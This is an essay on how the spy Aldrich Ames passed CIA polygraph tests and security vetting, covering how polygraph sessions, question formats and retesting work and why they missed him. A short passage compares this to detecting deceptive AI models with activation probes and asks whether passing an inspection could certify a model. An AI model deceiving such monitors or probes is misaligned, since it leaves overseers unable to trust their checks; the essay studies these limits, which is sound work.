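# How spies passed polygraph tests and security vetting, and what this implies for inspecting AI systems for loyalty

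## Security vetting and the Ames case in outline

Security vetting is the set of checks a government uses to decide whom to trust, and keep trusting, with secret information. In the United States it combines a background investigation, a formal decision to grant access, and a reinvestigation every few years of the employee's records, finances and acquaintances. Some agencies also use a polygraph, an instrument that records breathing, blood pressure or pulse, and skin conductance while a person answers questions. Aldrich Ames, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, went through all of these. From May 1985 he took money from the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, and later from its Russian successor. During those years he passed two polygraph examinations and a reinvestigation. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after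 he first approached the Soviets.

Ames was a trusted insider, a person with authorised access who may use it against the organisation. Vetting is meant to find such people, yet he kept passing. Most of the public evidence comes from two inquiries in 1994. The CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, led a team of twelve investigators and published an unclassified abstract of their findings. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report, *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), added evidence from the committee's own hearings and an interview with Ames in custody. But it relied heavily on Hitz's work, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than if they had been independent. Both inquiries' accounts of his motives depend largely on what Ames chose to tell them.

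### The layers of vetting

More than 3.2 million government employees and contractors held security clearances in 1993, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security* (1997), a chapter from a federal review of official secrecy. Each had gone through an entry investigation. Applicants listed their past homes, schools and jobs, their relatives and any criminal record, and investigators checked what they had written. For a Top Secret clearance in the early 1990s, investigators also interviewed neighbours, employers and former spouses, and collected police, credit, military and medical records. The CIA added a polygraph, a medical examination and a psychological evaluation. These checks were meant to catch agents whom a hostile service was trying to plant, and people whose past conduct suggested they would be unreliable.

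The file then went to an adjudicator, who decided whether to grant the clearance. Adjudicators weighed how serious, recent and frequent any misconduct was, and what might excuse it. Their job was to catch doubtful cases that investigators had only described. A 1993 Defense Department study found that over 96 percent of the department's decisions were favourable. A clearance made a person eligible for secrets at a given level. A separate rule, "need to know", was supposed to restrict each person to the secrets their job required, which would limit the harm from anyone the checks had missed. The Moynihan Commission found that agencies seldom applied the rule strictly.

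The reinvestigation was meant to catch changes after hiring, such as new debts, unexplained money and undeclared foreign friends. Holders of Top Secret clearances were due for one at least every five years. At the CIA it included another polygraph, which dropped the entry test's questions about drugs and crime and concentrated on espionage, sabotage and contact with foreign intelligence services. The prospect of a repeat test was also supposed to deter espionage. But the CIA began its five-year programme only in 1986 and soon fell behind. Ames had gone almost ten years without a polygraph when he was tested in spring 1986. He told the CIA Inspector General that espionage had been easier to contemplate partly because he did not expect a test soon.

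Between reinvestigations, the CIA depended on supervisors and on the reports officers filed about themselves. Officers had to declare foreign travel, meetings with foreign officials and close relationships with foreign nationals, and to account for the operational money they spent. Managers wrote regular performance appraisals. They could use this paperwork to notice when an officer's account of his work did not match what he was doing. Ames filed his reports late or not at all. He later said that he had deliberately held back reports on his Soviet contacts because complete ones might have shown contradictions.

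Two features of the vetting system mattered for a case like Ames's. First, it relied on the candour of the person under investigation. A 1996 Defense Department study cited by the Moynihan Commission found that in 81 percent of the cases in which incriminating information came to light, the subject had supplied it in an interview or on the questionnaire. Second, the system spent most of its resources on initial screening. Its designers in the early Cold War feared planted agents, and the commission named two, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, whom weak initial screening had let in. But the most damaging spies of recent years, including Ames, had begun spying only after long and trusted service. By his own account, Ames first thought of espionage between December 1984 and February 1985, more than twenty-two years after he joined, so screening in 1962 could not have detected an intention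 to spy.

### Ames's career and espionage

The main dates, as the two inquiries give them, are these:

- June 1962: The CIA hired Ames, aged 21, as a document analyst. In his entry polygraph he had admitted to taking a liquor store's delivery bicycle while drunk. He passed, and the background investigation found nothing against him in police or credit records.
- 1968 to 1983: He trained as an operations officer, whose job is to recruit and manage foreign sources, and then served in Turkey, at headquarters, in New York and in Mexico City.
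- September 1983: He became chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and blocking foreign spies, and the post opened to him every CIA operation that involved Soviet intelligence officers, anywhere in the world.
- 16 April 1985: He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer there, with a request for $50,000. The KGB paid him on 17 May.
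- 13 June 1985: He handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union.
- July 1986 to July 1989: He headed a branch in Rome that dealt with Soviet operations, and went on delivering documents. He had passed a polygraph in May 1986, before he left.
- September 1989: He returned to the Soviet division at headquarters. He moved to the CIA's Counterintelligence Center in October 1990, passed his reinvestigation and another polygraph in April 1991, and went to the Counternarcotics Center that December.
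- 21 February 1994: FBI agents arrested him near his home in Arlington, Virginia. He pleaded guilty in April and received a life sentence.

Ames died in prison on 5 January 2026, aged 84, as the Associated Press reported in *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies* (2026).

Ames described the April approach as a one-time swindle. A divorce and a new household had left him in debt, and he offered the KGB two or three cases that he considered worthless because the CIA believed the Soviets involved were already under KGB control. An outsider who often met Soviet officials would have drawn attention, but Ames's superiors had authorised him to meet Soviet embassy staff to assess them as potential sources. He could therefore have lunch openly with the diplomat who carried his messages and cash.

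The June handover is harder to explain, and Ames told the chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it still puzzled him. The KGB had not asked for the material or promised more money. Ames wrapped five to seven pounds of message traffic in plastic bags and carried it out of headquarters, knowing that guards no longer examined packages. He named the CIA's sources inside the KGB partly to protect himself. Those sources were the people best placed to learn of a spy in the CIA and report him, and the KGB would arrest them once it had their names.

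The Soviets executed ten of the agents Ames betrayed. He acknowledged passing information on more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases, and MCAC's *Aldrich Ames, CIA officer convicted of spying for Russia, dies* (2026) gives a similar count of compromised operations. A case need not be a recruited agent, so counts of the people he exposed are much lower. Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983, was giving secrets to the KGB at almost the same time and may have caused some of the early losses. But Howard could plausibly account for fewer than half of the twenty-odd operations that collapsed in 1985 and 1986, and by the end of 1985 the CIA had concluded that he could not explain all the losses.

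For this the KGB and its successor paid Ames about $2.5 million. His take-home salary from April 1985 to November 1993 came to $336,164, so espionage brought in more than seven times what the CIA did. (How the agency looked into his money, and what it made of the answer, belongs to the story of the 1991 reinvestigation.)

Ames escaped suspicion despite an uneven record at work. After his first overseas posting, his superiors judged him unsuited to the field. He did well in New York, and in early 1982 he ranked in the top tenth of his grade, but by about 1990 he was in the bottom tenth. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train. In Mexico City he was once too drunk after a traffic accident to answer the police, and one of his supervisors in Rome remembered him as drunk about three times a week. Colleagues in several posts saw him asleep at his desk. Hitz called him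 a "sloppy spy" who had nonetheless "earned his money", in a talk that The Harvard Crimson covered in *CIA Investigator Predicts More Ames Fallout*.

Ames was appointed in 1983 at the request of the officer who had supervised him in his good years in New York. His managers in Mexico City, who knew about his drinking and poor work, raised no objection, and his new supervisors never heard about either. Most of his lapses never reached his file, and in 31 years he did not receive one official reprimand. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought that an officer who had got through training, the polygraph and an overseas tour became a "member of the club", whose fitness nobody questioned again. If so, each check Ames passed made the next one a little less searching.

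Ames's drinking was a reason to keep him out of the most sensitive job in the Soviet division, but identifying him as a spy required a different kind of evidence. The CIA Inspector General pointed out that alcohol problems are common and spies are very rare, so drinking alone does not usefully predict espionage.

### False negatives, false positives and thresholds

A loyalty check can produce a false negative, in which a deceiver passes, or a false positive, in which a truthful person fails. Ames was a false negative on the polygraph twice. The Joint Security Commission, a panel that reported to the heads of the Defense Department and the CIA one week after his arrest, warned managers about both errors. FAS's *Personnel Security*, the commission's chapter on vetting as hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, cautions that where a polygraph result becomes the main measure of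 truth, some innocent people will be falsely accused and some guilty ones will escape.

Sensitivity is the share of deceivers whom a test catches. If ten spies take a test and eight fail it, its sensitivity is 80 percent, and the two who pass are false negatives. Sensitivity doesn't measure how often honest people fail, so an examiner who failed everybody would have a sensitivity of 100 percent.

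Most tests yield a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as deceptive. With a lower threshold, the examiner catches more spies but also accuses more honest employees. In its coverage of the National Research Council's 2003 review of the polygraph, IT World Canada quoted the explanation that if the threshold is too low, "many truthful people will get labelled as deceptive". To miss fewer spies without accusing more honest employees, an agency needs a test that better distinguishes between them.

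Polygraph errors are also more likely for some people than for others. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) identifies truthful people who are very anxious about the test as likely false positives, and people who use countermeasures, or deliberate tricks to beat the test, as likely false negatives. Those false negatives are a problem for an agency looking for spies, because a trained intelligence officer has both the motive and the opportunity to learn countermeasures.

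People who want to verify AI systems are asking much the same question. A company that lets an AI model write its code or run programs on its computers has given the model authorised access, and would like to know in advance whether the model will misuse it. Asking the model settles little, because a model trained or prompted to deceive could give the same reassuring answers as an honest one. Some researchers therefore record the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text, and train a simple classifier on them, known as a probe, to detect a property such as deception. Like the polygraph, a probe is attractive because it offers a signal that does not depend on taking anyone's word. But a probe also gives a score, so its users have to pick a threshold and accept some false alarms and some misses. A harder question is whether passing an inspection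 could ever certify a model, meaning that the pass would be enough reason to trust the model and give it access, which is roughly how the CIA treated Ames's passes.

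## How a polygraph examination works

A polygraph examination combines an interview with physiological measurement. The examiner first talks with the subject, and this conversation influences the bodily responses that the instrument records and the examiner then interprets. The National Research Council therefore described a result as the product of both interrogation and measurement, and considered it misleading to treat the examination as measurement alone.

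### A session from start to finish

The US Department of Energy, which oversees nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening about 800 employees and contractors with polygraphs in March 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The National Research Council described the department's procedure in 2003. Other agencies used different questions and equipment, but the standard techniques all begin with an interview.

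This interview usually lasts from thirty minutes to two hours. The examiner obtains consent, asks about the examinee's health and explains the instrument. They then go through the questions together, and the examinee answers each one before recording starts, so no question should be a surprise during the test. They also agree on what the terms in the questions mean. In February 2015 the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, told examiners to define "unauthorised disclosure" at this stage. As the Federation of American Scientists reported in *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks*, examiners must explain that an unauthorised recipient is anyone without a clearance or a need to know, including journalists.

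The examiner also tries to convince the examinee that the instrument works, because someone who expects every lie to show should react more strongly when lying. In one common demonstration, the examinee picks a playing card and then, connected to the instrument, denies having picked each card in turn. The examiner then points out the lie on the chart. Some examiners cheat to make these demonstrations convincing. The National Research Council found mixed evidence on whether such demonstrations make the test more accurate.

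The examiner next fastens one air-filled tube around the chest and another around the abdomen to record breathing, places metal plates on two fingers to measure skin conductance, and wraps a blood pressure cuff around the upper arm. The examinee answers each question with an unemotional yes or no. One run through the questions takes four to seven minutes. The examiner then deflates the cuff, lets the examinee rest, and starts another run. At the Department of Energy, a supervisor watched from another room, and a video recorded the examinee's face beside the moving sensor traces.

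The examiner scores the charts by comparing a person's responses with one another, because people differ so much in how strongly their bodies react that the absolute size of a response is a poor guide to honesty. In a widely used system, the examiner compares the response to each relevant question, which concerns the matter under investigation, with the response to a comparison question on each channel. The examiner rates each difference on a seven-point scale, adds up the ratings and checks the total against fixed thresholds. The Department of Energy's examiners then reported a "significant response", "no significant response" or "no opinion".

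Agency policy determines what happens after an inconclusive chart. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) describes testimony from a 2016 criminal case that the FBI treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Charles Honts, a psychologist and one of the polygraph's leading defenders, estimated that under this policy 83 percent of the innocent people the FBI tested would face interrogation.

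When an examinee responds strongly to a relevant question, the examiner confronts them, typically by saying "You seem to be having a problem in the area of" and naming the topic. If the examinee explains that the question was unclear, the examiner rewords it and runs the series again. If an examinee's explanation doesn't satisfy the examiner, the questioning continues. An older Department of Defense directive, *Directive Number 5210.48*, required an in-depth interview immediately after any chart that indicated deception.

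Confrontation can produce information that the agency would not otherwise have had, but it also makes it harder to judge the test's accuracy from its record. Examiners often count an admission as a correct detection even when the charts showed nothing and nobody has confirmed the admission. In those cases the interrogation produced the admission, and a machine that measured nothing might have worked as well if the examinee believed in it.

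Finally, other examiners check the charts. At the Department of Energy, a peer, a supervisor and a quality control examiner each reviewed them, usually on the same day. A session that raised no problems took about two and a half hours in all. The reviewers could correct a misread chart, but they had no way to know how the examinee would have responded to a different interview.

### Three question formats

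Examiners use three main formats, which differ in what they compare with the relevant question. The sample questions below come from the National Research Council and the Congressional Research Service.

| Format | Relevant question | Compared with | Sign of deception or hidden knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant-irrelevant | "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" | "Is today Monday?" "Are you in New Jersey?" | A stronger response to the bank question |
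| Comparison question | "Did you take the file home yesterday?" | "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" | A stronger response to the file question |
| Concealed information | Did the burglar enter by the kitchen door? (the true detail) | The front entrance, a bathroom window, the balcony, a room on the second floor | The strongest response to the true detail, across several sets of questions |

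The relevant-irrelevant format is the oldest. Its flaw is that an innocent person also has reason to react more to an accusation of bank robbery than to a question about the day of the week. Examiners choose their own questions and usually judge the charts by eye, so researchers cannot establish how accurate the format is in general. The National Security Agency was still using it to screen staff in 2003. In *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from the British security research centre CREST, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin, who defends polygraph testing, called the format very poor and thought nobody should use it.

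The comparison question format is meant to correct this flaw by giving innocent people something else to worry about. Most people have taken some small thing from work. The examiner asks about this and leads the examinee to deny it, for example by implying that a person who admits petty theft is the kind of person who would take the file. An innocent examinee should then worry more about the false denial than about the file. A guilty examinee lies in response to both questions, but should react more to the one about the file because it is the greater threat.

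Using comparison questions takes some skill. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who argued against Grubin in the CREST debate, pointed out that the examiner has to guess what the examinee has done in the past and then mislead the examinee about why the question matters. In a "directed-lie" version, the examiner tells the examinee to answer the comparison question falsely, which removes the guesswork and allows every examinee to be asked the same questions. Honts and Reavy compared the two versions in an experiment (*The comparison question polygraph test*, 2015). They found no clear difference in accuracy and preferred the directed lie because it was easier to standardise.

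The concealed information format tests whether a person recognizes details of a crime. In a burglary case, the examiner might list five ways the burglar could have come in, only one of which is true. The true one should stand out to the burglar. Someone who was never there should find all five equally plausible, and so has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the true one. If the examiner asks five such questions, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the true answer every time is (1/5)⁵, or about 3 in 10,000.

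That figure assumes that no answer stands out to an innocent person. The National Research Council gives the example of a murder with a nickel-plated revolver. A suspect who owns an unregistered pistol of another kind might react to questions about handguns without knowing anything about the murder. Even so, Vrij considers this the best polygraph test available. Honts and colleagues are less impressed, because nobody has established its accuracy outside the laboratory and the conditions for using it are rare. They estimate that even in Japan, the one country that relies on it widely, police used it in about 0.6 percent of the criminal cases they investigated in 2018.

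An agency cannot use this format to screen its staff for unknown espionage. To write the questions, the examiner needs details of a particular event that only investigators and participants know, such as where a spy left a package. In routine screening, the agency doesn't know whether anyone has spied, so the examiner has no true detail to hide among the false ones.

### The Test for Espionage and Sabotage

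Several US agencies have therefore screened employees with a directed-lie test called the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the Defense Department's polygraph school developed. The National Research Council describes it as a repeated series of questions about espionage, sabotage, unauthorised foreign contacts and unauthorised release of information. Typical relevant questions are "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" and "Have you had any unauthorized foreign contact?" For comparison, an examiner might tell examinees to answer no when asked whether they told even one lie in the first twenty years of their life.

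The examiner scores the responses on the seven-point scale, and thresholds fixed in advance determine whether the total is significant, not significant or inconclusive. A significant response normally leads to more questioning, and perhaps to further testing on a single topic. The Department of Energy usually began with this test, although its examiners could choose another. Its full examination also covered terrorism and damage to government or defence systems. In a leaflet for employees, the department said its topics were identical to those that eleven other federal agencies used for screening.

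The fixed questions and thresholds leave the examiner less room to influence the result, but they don't make the questions more specific. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" refers to one act on one day, and the examinee knows whether it happened. "Have you disclosed classified information to any unauthorized person?" covers a whole career. Suppose two engineers have each once told a colleague more than the colleague was cleared to know. If one has forgotten it and the other still worries about it, their charts may look quite different, even though they committed the same small infraction. The National Research Council thought careful instructions could reduce this variation but not remove it.

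A general question may also work less well on the guilty. The Council thought it reasonable to suppose that a guilty person reacts more strongly to a concrete description of what he did than to the name of a category. Narrower questions have a different problem. Vrij, discussing tests of sex offenders on probation, noted that a person asked about one forbidden activity can truthfully say no while doing another. For these reasons the Council judged that screening is almost certainly less accurate than testing about a specific event.

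### The theory and its weaknesses

The usual theory is that a liar fears the relevant question more than the others, and that this fear shows in the body. In 1917 William Marston, an early researcher, attributed a liar's raised blood pressure to fear. For a chart to reveal a lie, lying on the relevant question must produce a mental state that the comparison question does not. That state must cause bodily changes that the instrument records and the scoring system picks out, and the same pattern must have no other cause in the session.

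The last condition fails most clearly. The National Research Council concluded that no bodily response is unique to deception. A truthful person may fear that the examiner won't believe them. The Council gives the example of a weapons scientist, who might well react more to a question about espionage than to one about petty theft, simply because the accusation is graver. Someone who has been harmed by a false accusation may respond to a new one with fear or anger. A new or unexpected stimulus also produces a response, and so many things affect skin conductance that an examiner can seldom tell which one caused a change. A trivial lie may produce little response.

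Researchers have proposed other mechanisms, such as a conflict between the habit of telling the truth and the motive to lie, or an emotional reaction learned during the crime that the question brings back. But under these theories, too, truthful people can react like liars, and the Council found no studies that tested the theories against one another. It called the theoretical rationale for the polygraph "quite weak".

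There is a problem of logic here too. Experiments usually measure how often liars react, while an examiner needs to know how often a person who reacts is lying. The Council relates the two probabilities like this:

P(response given lie) × P(lie) = P(lie given response) × P(response)

The probability of a strong response given a lie equals the probability of a lie given a strong response only if lies and strong responses are equally common. If many truthful people also react strongly, strong responses are more common than lies, and a response is weaker evidence of lying. An examiner might therefore be unsure whether a person who reacts is lying, even if an experiment had shown that every liar reacts.

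The examiner's expectations may add to the error. In security screening, examiners reasonably assume that almost nobody they test is a spy. The Council suggested that they may therefore conduct relaxed sessions, in which even a deceptive person reacts weakly. The Council was mostly extrapolating from classroom and laboratory research, but if it is right, this effect would have helped an established officer like Ames. An examiner who already suspects someone may instead provoke responses that seem to confirm the suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a small number of people seem unable to pass, for reasons that neither they nor their examiners can work out.

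### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage had already moved away from fear as the explanation and appealed instead to the orienting response, the body's reaction to something new or personally significant, such as hearing one's own name across a noisy room. In this view, a strong response shows that a question matters to the examinee, but not necessarily that the answer was a lie. The National Research Council did not take the argument very seriously, because examiners' practice contradicts it. Examiners go through the questions beforehand, which should weaken an orienting response. They also choose comparison questions to provoke a reaction, when the theory calls for bland ones. And an examiner who relied on orienting would ask about espionage in several different ways, to separate a reaction to the subject from other reactions.

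In *Preliminary process theory does not validate the comparison question test*, Ben-Shakhar, Gamer and colleagues (2015) made a similar objection to a newer version of the orienting theory. They argued that its supporters had cited a good deal of neuroscience without specifying how it connected to the questions examiners ask, and that no psychological theory could make up for the test's lack of proper control and standardisation.

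Honts's better reply is that a test can be useful before anyone fully understands it. Doctors have prescribed aspirin since the late 1800s, and still no one can fully explain how it works. Honts and colleagues combined 138 sets of data and found that the comparison question test separated liars from truthful people much better than unaided judgement did. (How far such accuracy figures can be trusted is a separate dispute.) The test worked even in experiments that offered no reward or penalty, so fear cannot be essential to it. Honts and colleagues prefer explanations based on attention, how much a question stands out, or the mental effort of lying. Higher stakes would then improve the test because they fix a guilty person's attention on the relevant questions and an innocent person's on the comparison questions.

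This answers the claim that nobody should use a test without a complete theory, and it undermines the simple explanation that liars react because they are frightened. But Honts and his co-authors acknowledge that the newer explanations are largely untested. These explanations also don't remove the old difficulty, since a question about espionage may stand out for an innocent weapons scientist too. Two of the three are licensed polygraph examiners who also testify as expert witnesses. On the other side, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar concluded in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question test* (2019) that the quality of research had changed little since 2003 and that the Council's conclusions still stood.

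The aspirin comparison is least convincing for security screening. Researchers can test aspirin on the kind of patients who will take it. The National Research Council accepted that a long record of correct results can justify a test without much theory, if the record comes from people like those the agency will test. No such record exists for spies, and one is unlikely, because agencies cannot assemble and examine a large sample of active spies. Almost all the field data that Honts and his co-authors analysed came from police examiners working on crimes. An agency would need a sound theory of why the polygraph works to extend those results to a CIA officer answering general questions about espionage, and there is no such theory.

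A theory would also help an agency judge how well the test works against people who try to defeat it. The National Research Council concluded that countermeasures may reduce the polygraph's accuracy, especially when used by people who pose serious security threats. Effective countermeasures could seriously undermine any value that screening has. The Council could not establish whether examiners can reliably detect countermeasures when they look for them. It asked the federal agencies for any classified research on the question, but they provided none.

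## How Ames passed his polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991

Ames said he was never trained to beat the polygraph. In 1986 he reacted to a question about recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, and in 1991 to one about concealed foreign contacts. Both times the CIA tested him again and passed him. People who have studied the case disagree about whether the examiners explained away a warning, spoiled the test by being too friendly, or used a method that could not have caught him.

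Most of the public evidence about the two examinations comes from a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Its footnotes cite the CIA Inspector General's full report and a committee staff memo for the details. Most of the documents it cites were still classified when the committee published it.

### The examination of 2 May 1986

The CIA tested Ames at the end of his Italian course, two months before he left for Rome. By then he had been selling secrets to the KGB for a year. He recalled being "very anxious and tremendously worried" when he heard about the test.

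The questions covered unauthorised contact with foreign intelligence services, unauthorised disclosure of classified information, and financial irresponsibility. Ames reacted consistently when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him (asked him to work for it). The examiner apparently saw no reaction to the other counterintelligence questions.

When asked about the reaction, Ames said he was sensitive to the subject because "we know that the Soviets are out there somewhere". The examiner asked more about pitches, and Ames said that he had taken part in his division's pitches to Soviet officials, that a recent defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that someone might pitch him in Rome, where he was about to move. The examiner decided that Ames had voiced his worries, repeated the counterintelligence questions with an emphasis on pitches, and this time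 judged him truthful. The examiner described him as "bright [and] direct", and supervisors agreed with the result.

Ames's reasons were plausible, and at least some were true. The defector he had in mind may have been Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel he had helped question in 1985, who went back to the Soviets that November. But an honest officer and a spy in the same job could both have given these answers.

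The question also fitted his case badly. Ames had approached the KGB himself, so he could have told himself that nobody had pitched him. But the KGB had replied that it wanted to continue, and had later promised him $2 million. The chart could not show whether his reaction came from a lie, from doubt about what counted as one, or from fear that the examiner was getting close.

Two years earlier, the American Polygraph Association (1984) had published a rule for this situation. Examiners must give people a reasonable chance to explain a reaction, but must not accept the explanation "without verification". John Sullivan, a CIA examiner for thirty-one years, writes in *CIA and the Polygraph* (2017) that the CIA kept its distance from the association and discouraged examiners from joining.

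Checking Ames's explanation might not have helped much. A call to his division would have confirmed that he worked on Soviet recruitment and was leaving for Rome, but not that these facts had caused his reaction. Repeating the questions was also weak evidence, because a calmer second chart might mean either that an honest man had stopped worrying or that a spy had learned that the examiner believed his story.

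The CIA did have more useful information. In July 1985 Ames had stopped filing reports on his meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat who carried his messages and cash. The FBI knew the meetings were continuing and asked the CIA for the reports more than once. An examiner who knew this could have asked Ames how often he had met Chuvakhin and whether Chuvakhin had given him money. Those questions would have been much closer to a specific-incident test.

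The CIA Inspector General called the 1986 examination "deficient" and described problems in the polygraph programme. With reinvestigations behind schedule, managers stressed the number of completed examinations, which many examiners took to mean that quantity mattered more than quality. Managers also preferred generalists to specialists, a policy many examiners blamed for a loss of experience.

Sullivan rates the examiners more highly. He says three graduates of the CIA's own polygraph school tested Ames in 1986 and 1991, and he considers the school's graduates the best trained in the programme's history. But the school opened in 1984, with a nine-month course. A graduate with no earlier polygraph experience could have had little more than a year and a half of practice by May 1986.

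The value of a correct result is also disputed. In *A Rejoinder on Polygraph*, a letter on the Federation of American Scientists' website, Sullivan estimated that Ames had already done more than 90 percent of his damage by the time of this test. Even if that is right, Ames's espionage might have ended almost eight years earlier if he had failed the test in 1986.

### The two sessions of April 1991

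By 1991 the CIA officers investigating the loss of the agency's Soviet sources knew that Ames had more money than his salary could explain, and they wanted him to take a polygraph. They waited until his five-yearly test was due so that it would look routine.

Ames took a polygraph test on 12 April 1991. The Office of Security, which ran the polygraph programme, received the results of his background investigation the same day, but nobody gave them to the examiner, and no rule required anyone to. The examiner and a supervisor knew there was some question about Ames's money, but neither remembered seeing the investigators' memo or discussing its details.

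In the interview before the test, Ames brought up his finances himself. He said that his money came mainly from his mother-in-law, that he owned property in Colombia, and that a few small investments had done well. The examiner then asked the standard question about whether he was concealing any financial difficulties from the agency. Ames said no and showed no reaction. The question might have exposed an officer with secret debts, but it was a poor one for Ames, who was rich and may well have been telling the truth.

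The examiner did not ask about Ames's house or cash deposits. CIA officials said that they regarded the test as routine and had no instructions to do anything special, and that the investigators did not want to alert him. But keeping the test routine made it less useful, because the examiner had only general questions to ask, even though Ames's finances raised specific ones. Ames had expected this examination to be more direct and pointed than the last.

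Ames also showed no reaction when he denied working for a foreign intelligence service. But he reacted when the examiner asked about concealed contacts with foreign nationals, and he was still reacting after several hours. He was hiding such contacts, having secretly met KGB officers in Vienna in June 1990 and in Bogotá that December, but his denial of espionage was the more serious lie. An examiner who took both results at face value might have suspected an undeclared friendship more readily than espionage.

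Following normal CIA practice, the examiner called the test incomplete and told Ames to come back. Four days later a different examiner tested him, saw no reaction to any question, and passed him. This examiner noted that Ames was much less responsive overall than before. That should have made the result less reassuring, because when a person hardly responds to anything, the lack of a response to one question is weak evidence that the answer was true.

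In a note for the file, the first examiner wrote that Ames was probably not a spy, but was still "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". The examiner knew about Ames's money only in outline, and the doubt did not come from the polygraph charts. Both examiners later told the CIA Inspector General that fuller information could have significantly changed how they tested Ames.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994) lists this failure of coordination among its main findings. The doubt had little effect in 1991, when Ames's passing result made the investigators less suspicious of him and helped persuade them to pause their inquiry.

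The official result of the 1991 test left out Ames's reactions. According to the CIA Inspector General, the Office of Security recorded that he had completed the test with no indications of deception. But the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* reported that a draft of the Inspector General's report described the polygraph office as passing him twice "despite some indications of deception". Someone who saw only the official result would not have known that he had needed a second attempt.

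### How retesting affects the result

The CIA's examiners were following a common screening procedure. *Issues on Validity* (1985), an article in the journal *Polygraph*, describes a similar system for job applicants. Applicants who do not react pass at once, while the examiner questions the others and may then run more charts. The article argues that an agency therefore needs to know how valid the whole system is, not just one test.

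Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of spies and 10 percent of honest employees react in a single round of questions. The examiner retests everyone who reacts and fails only those who react again. If the two rounds are independent, the examiner catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of spies and fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of honest employees. Retesting clears nine in ten of the honest employees who reacted, but it also clears 16 percent of all spies. In practice, the same person will often react the same way twice, so both effects will be smaller.

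Ames reacted during his polygraph tests in both 1986 and 1991, and then passed. An agency might reasonably accept the risk of passing a spy who reacts in order to avoid ruining the careers of honest employees. But it should then treat a pass after a reaction as weaker evidence than a pass without one. The CIA's records made the two look alike.

### The FBI's rereading of the charts

In June 1993 the FBI examined the 1986 charts and disagreed with the CIA. It thought the CIA examiner had never resolved Ames's reaction to the question about pitches. It also found significant signs of deception in his answers about unauthorised disclosure of classified material, where the examiner had apparently seen none. Ames's file contained no record of further testing on that subject and no explanation.

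If the FBI was right, the polygraph recorded evidence of Ames's lies, but the CIA's staff missed some of it and explained the rest away. This is the most encouraging explanation for supporters of the polygraph, because better examiners could fix the problem.

But the FBI already had strong reasons to suspect Ames. By August 1992 a joint CIA and FBI team had found that he made large cash deposits after meeting Chuvakhin, usually on the next business day. The FBI began an intensive investigation of him in spring 1993, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997). In June he was a leading suspect, but investigators became certain he was a spy only that September, when they found a note to the Russians in his household rubbish.

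A suspicion like this can affect how someone reads a chart. Each chart contains many small changes, and a reader who expects deception may count a borderline one as a reaction. The same reader might find similar changes in honest officers' charts, but nobody has a reason to reread those.

Such disagreements also arise over people who were never proven to be spies. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, passed a polygraph, but an FBI expert who later looked at the same results concluded that he had not told the truth. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, not to espionage.

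Ames's colleagues spent their careers trying to recruit Soviets and knew that the Soviets might try to recruit them, so honest officers might also have reacted to the question about pitches. To judge the CIA examiner fairly, one would need to know how often they did. Accepting Ames's explanation was reasonable if many of them reacted, but a serious mistake if almost none did.

Polygraphs can also cast suspicion on innocent people. In 1988 the CIA investigated an employee in the same division who had long had difficulty getting through routine polygraphs and was spending far more than a CIA salary. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, and the employee had nothing to do with the lost agents. Based on the polygraph alone, the CIA would have had more reason to suspect this employee than Ames.

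### Whether the examiners were too friendly

Several current and former examiners gave the CIA Inspector General a different explanation, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. They thought the examiners in 1986 and 1991 had been too friendly, so Ames did not fear detection, and a person without that fear may not respond physically to a lie. In their view, the charts were invalid rather than misread. If so, the FBI's rereading was worthless too, because it relied on the same charts.

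Ames's own account supports this only in part. He was frightened before the 1986 test. The KGB had given him no training, only the advice to "just relax, don't worry, you have nothing to fear". Passing in 1986 made him more confident and less anxious. He was still apprehensive in 1991, but he thought of the test as "rolling the dice" and believed he might have had trouble even if he had been telling the truth. An examinee who thinks the result is largely luck has less reason to fear that a lie will show, which may help explain his weak responses in the final session.

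It does not explain why he reacted in 1986, or for several hours on 12 April 1991. The examiners' argument also depends on the theory that fear produces the response, which many of the polygraph's defenders have abandoned. The argument is also hard to test, because if every missed spy proves that the examiner made a mistake, no result could count against the polygraph. Supervisors had approved the 1986 examination, and the complaint about its atmosphere came after everyone knew that Ames was a spy.

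Sullivan's account of the period is mixed on whether examiners were lenient. He says managers told them that if they weren't getting complaints, they weren't doing their job. But he also says that in the late 1980s the CIA fired seven examiners for rigging tests so that people would pass. He does not connect those examiners with Ames.

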